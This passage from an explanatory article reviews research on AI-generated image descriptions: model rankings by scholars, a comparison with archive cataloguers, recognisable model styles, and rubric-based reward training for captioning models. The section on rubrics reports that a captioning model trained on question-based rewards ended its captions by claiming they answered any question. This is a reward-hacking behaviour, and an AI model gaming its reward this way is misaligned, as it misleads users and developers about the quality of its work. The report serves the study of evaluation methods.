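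The method is called paired because each draw keeps both models' scores for an image together. Some images are hard for both models, and pairing removes that shared difficulty from the comparison. If we drew each model's scores separately, the range for the ten images would widen to about −0.5 to +1.1.

### Four models on historical images

In *Seeing History Unseen*, Mähr and Twente tested four cheap models on 20 images from a project on the history of Basel, Switzerland, including maps, posters, archaeological drawings and charts. Every model got the same German instructions, the image at the same size, and the project's catalogue data, such as the title and date. The instructions asked for 90 to 180 characters of alt text, or up to 400 for complex maps and tables. No model refused an image, but Mähr and Twente would have left any refused image for a person to describe.

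Twenty-one humanities scholars then ranked the four texts for each image from 1 (best) to 4, which gave 420 ranks per model. The average ranks below are calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Times ranked first | Times ranked last | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 8B | 114 | 72 | 2.34 |
| GPT-4o mini | 132 | 103 | 2.38 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88 | 108 | 2.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 86 | 137 | 2.72 |

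GPT-4o mini came first most often, but Qwen had a slightly better average rank because it came last much less often. Mähr and Twente found no significant difference among the four models (p = 0.11). A test with 20 images would detect only large differences, though, so the models may still differ in quality.

Their test used the median rank for each image, which discards some information. In a rough bootstrap of the average ranks from the published counts, Gemini ranked 0.34 places below GPT-4o mini, with a 95% range of about 0.05 to 0.63, which excludes zero. But four models make six pairs, and testing more pairs makes it more likely that one will look different by chance. Widening the range to allow for six tests gives −0.05 to 0.73. Gemini's gap to Qwen was slightly larger, at 0.38 places, but it varied more from image to image, so its range includes zero even without the adjustment.

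These calculations resample the images rather than the 420 individual rankings. All 21 scholars ranked the same four texts for each image, so one model's bad description of a map would affect 21 rankings at once. Treating the rankings as independent would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

A good rank doesn't show that a text is accurate. For a leaflet by a women's group, 14 of the 21 scholars ranked Gemini's text first, although it described two people climbing a staircase as walking down it. The top-ranked text for a chart of stadium attendance explained the football figures but not the concert figures. For an antisemitic caricature from 1898, the top-ranked text described a woman asking a "rich Jew" for money. Mähr and Twente object that this repeats the stereotype uncritically. The text begins by calling the picture an antisemitic caricature, but "a figure drawn as a stereotype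 of a rich Jew" would have made it clearer that the stereotype was the artist's.

The scholars who rated the descriptions were asked mainly to consider whether each one gave a concise account of what matters, avoided phrases such as "image of", and included context only where it helped. Accuracy wasn't one of the main criteria. None of the scholars took part as a blind or low-vision reader, which Mähr and Twente call a crucial gap. The models take about two to four seconds per image and cost less than half a cent, which a small archive can afford, so most of the cost would be for people to check the texts.

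### A model against human experts

Abele, Anders and colleagues (2025) compared a model, InternVL2, with professional image cataloguers in *ArchiveGPT*. They chose 40 cards from a German archaeological archive, each with one or more photographs and a handwritten or typed label. The cataloguers and the model filled in the same ten-field form for each card, and both could read the label. Then 139 people, 29 of them experts in archives or archaeology, saw all 80 entries with the photographs but without the labels. They rated each entry's accuracy and usefulness from 0 to 100 and guessed whether AI had written it.

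Participants rated the specialists' entries as more accurate and more useful, and identified the source correctly 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The experts weren't significantly better at this than anyone else. After the experiment, participants' average willingness to use AI tools fell from 5.43 to 5.09 on a seven-point scale.

The comparison favoured the model. It wrote three entries for each card, and a non-expert picked the best one without visible errors. That entry was then translated into German, and an expert checked it. The specialists' entries were checked only for typing errors. The model lost despite this help, which strengthens the case for the specialists. But the results are for a model with human editors, and its unedited entries would probably have done worse.

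The accuracy ratings are harder to interpret. A participant who saw a photograph of a brooch without its label could rarely check where or when it was dug up, so the ratings partly measure how plausible an entry sounded. Participants also had to guess whether AI had written each entry, which may have made them suspicious of certain phrasing.

### Recognisable styles

A text can be recognisable without being bad, although Abele and colleagues treat the difficulty of telling an AI entry from a human one as a sign of quality, and the AI entries that people rated higher were harder to identify. In *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o describe 10,000 images under the same length limits, using three prompts that ranged from "Describe the image" to a request for everything visible. They then trained a small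 language model to identify which of the three had written a description, and it was right 99.7% of the time on new images. Fifteen people who had studied 50 examples were right 78% of the time, while guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical phrases | "lighting suggests", "composition creates" | "slightly low angle", "eye level view" | "image depicts", "sunny day" |
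| Basic colour words per description | 2.96 | 5.18 | 2.09 |
| Most common place for detail | Second (59%) | First (84%) | Third (72%) |

The models evidently differ in what they tend to mention, as well as in wording. Accuracy stayed above 95% after another model had paraphrased the descriptions, and was still 93% when only keywords were left. Most of these differences disappeared when image generators drew pictures from the descriptions, and accuracy was then at most 50%. This is another reason for caution about the museum test by Jiang and colleagues, which judged descriptions by the pictures generated from them.

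These three models are old, but the finding still matters for blind comparisons. Researchers often remove the models' names to prevent favouritism, but the style may still reveal the source. A judge may prefer text that resembles its own, or may treat remarks about camera angles and lighting as signs of careful observation. Tao and colleagues tested whether style is recognisable but did not test whether judges reward it.

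A team could test whether wording affects the judge's scores by having one model rewrite all the descriptions in the same plain style, without adding or removing facts, and then scoring them again. If the ranking changes, the original wording probably influenced the judge. People would have to check a sample of the rewrites, because the rewriting model could introduce errors. The rewrites should still differ in content, because a model that mentions more colours may deserve a higher score for detail.

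### When the rubric becomes the training target

When developers train a model with a rubric, the model learns whatever raises its score, which can change its writing in ways they didn't intend. If the criteria for the market photograph cover the tulips and the wheelchair but not guesses, training won't discourage the model from making guesses, such as inventing a husband. Huang and colleagues describe this problem in CapRL-3B, a captioning model that another team had trained with rewards based on multiple-choice questions. It often ended its captions by saying they contained enough information to answer any question about the image.

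RubiCap uses criteria written for each image:

1. Five models, the "teachers", each describe the image, and so does the smaller model that is going to be trained.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro looks for things that at least three teachers mention and the smaller model misses or gets wrong.
3. It turns each of these into a pass/fail criterion, with a weight of 3 for critical failures, 2 for important ones and 1 for minor ones.
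4. During training, the smaller model writes four new captions for the image, and a text-only judge marks them against the criteria.
5. Training makes captions that score above the average of the four more likely, and those below it less likely.

If $y_m$ is 1 when a caption meets criterion $m$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $w_m$ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

$$\text{reward}=\frac{\sum_m w_m y_m}{\sum_m w_m}.$$

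Suppose the rubric for the market photograph gives 3 points for mentioning what the woman is doing, 2 for the man behind her and 1 for the colour of the tulips. "A woman puts yellow tulips into a bucket" would score 4 out of 6, or 0.67.

The second step is risky because the teachers' consensus can include interpretations as well as objects. If three of the five teachers described the man as the woman's husband, the criteria might require captions to include that guess. Gemini can see the image and might reject the guess, but the judge that marks the captions can't see the image.

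The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained with different rewards on the same images. GPT-4.1 judged its captions against those of the untrained model and against captions that people dictated and a language model tidied up.

| Reward during training | Wins against the untrained model | Wins against the human captions |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 54.0% |
| Word overlap with a reference | 59.6% | 56.2% |
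| A judge's 0–10 score | 66.2% | 61.0% |
| A judge's 0–10 score, with a reference | 67.2% | 59.4% |
| RubiCap's criteria | 70.8% | 67.4% |

RubiCap did best, but the test had only 500 images, so each percentage has a margin of error of about four points. Its lead over the 0–10 scores is clearer when the comparison is with human captions than with the untrained model's captions. Criteria specific to each image worked better than general ones. In a separate test on a 3-billion-parameter model, RubiCap's criteria produced a win rate of 67.6% against the untrained version, compared with 55.6% for four general criteria such as clarity and conciseness.

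Since GPT-4.1 preferred even the untrained model's captions to the human ones, it may simply like the way models write. Huang and colleagues tried several other judges in a blind ranking of five sources, and RubiCap came first under all of them. One judge, GPT-5, had also been a teacher, but Claude Sonnet 5 had not. The ranking used a strict formula,

$$\frac{\text{accuracy}+\text{completeness}+\text{clarity}}{3}-1.5\times\text{hallucination penalty},$$

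with each part scored from 0 to 10. The prompt told judges to give even plausible but unverifiable claims a penalty of 2 to 4. A guessed marriage could therefore cost 3 to 6 points.

Huang and colleagues also had people compare captions in blind pairs. Annotators chose the RubiCap model's caption 61% of the time against a model with 72 billion parameters and 70% against one with 32 billion. This is good evidence that the gains weren't just a quirk of AI judges, though the write-up doesn't give the number of annotators. The annotators also noticed that the untrained model often included Chinese, Japanese or Arabic text in English captions. Some of RubiCap's advantage over that model may come from fixing this fault, but that wouldn't explain its success against the larger models.

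RubiCap's criteria stay fixed once training starts, so they can't cover faults that appear later. Ji and colleagues instead generate new criteria as the model changes. For each image, Qwen3-VL-8B writes 16 captions. A second copy of the model compares four of them with the image and two reference captions, writes criteria based on that comparison, and then scores all 16. The instructions require precise criteria, because a caption that gave the wrong number of columns could still meet a vague one such as "mentions a grid of cars".

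Only the captioning copy learns directly from the scores. The second copy follows it slowly. If $\theta$ stands for the captioning copy's parameters and $\phi$ for the second copy's, each update is

$$\phi_{\text{new}}=0.99\,\phi_{\text{old}}+0.01\,\theta.$$

This "momentum" update is meant to adapt the judge as the captions change while preserving its ability to judge. In tests on two collections of images, the model trained with this update beat the original Qwen3-VL-8B 72.1% of the time. The win rate was 66.6% when the second copy never changed and 68.7% when the latest captioning copy replaced it after every update.

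Across all five collections, Ji and colleagues' model won 72.8% of comparisons with the original when Gemini 3.1 Pro judged and 68.8% when GPT-5.6 Sol did. Their version of RubiCap, rebuilt with newer models, won 69.9% and 62.2% respectively. Neither judge was fully independent, because Gemini had written the criteria for the rebuilt RubiCap, and GPT-5.5, which is related to GPT-5.6 Sol, had written the examples from which Ji and colleagues' model first learned its roles. But both judges put the new method ahead, so a preference for related models is unlikely to explain the whole lead.

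Training rewards can't show which method is better, because the two methods were scored on different criteria. RubiCap's average reward levelled off at about 0.76, compared with 0.58 for the new method, but both judges preferred the new method's captions. RubiCap's higher reward may only mean that its criteria were easier to meet.

People never compared the trained model's captions. Ji and colleagues checked their judges against human preferences on 500 pairs of captions, and Gemini agreed with people on 86% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 83%. But those captions came from an untrained Qwen model and GPT-5.6. The judges might be less reliable on captions from a model that has learned to score well with an AI judge. The agreement figures are also hard to interpret without knowing how often people preferred GPT-5.6's captions, since a program that always chose those captions might have agreed with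 people nearly as often.

Question answering provides the best evidence for the new method that doesn't rely on a judge's preferences. A language model that saw only the captions averaged 67.2 on five sets of questions with the new method's captions, 66.3 with the rebuilt RubiCap's and 63.2 with the original model's. The new captions therefore contain more useful information, but the improvement over RubiCap is small. People would have to compare the two models' captions directly to find out whether readers would notice it.
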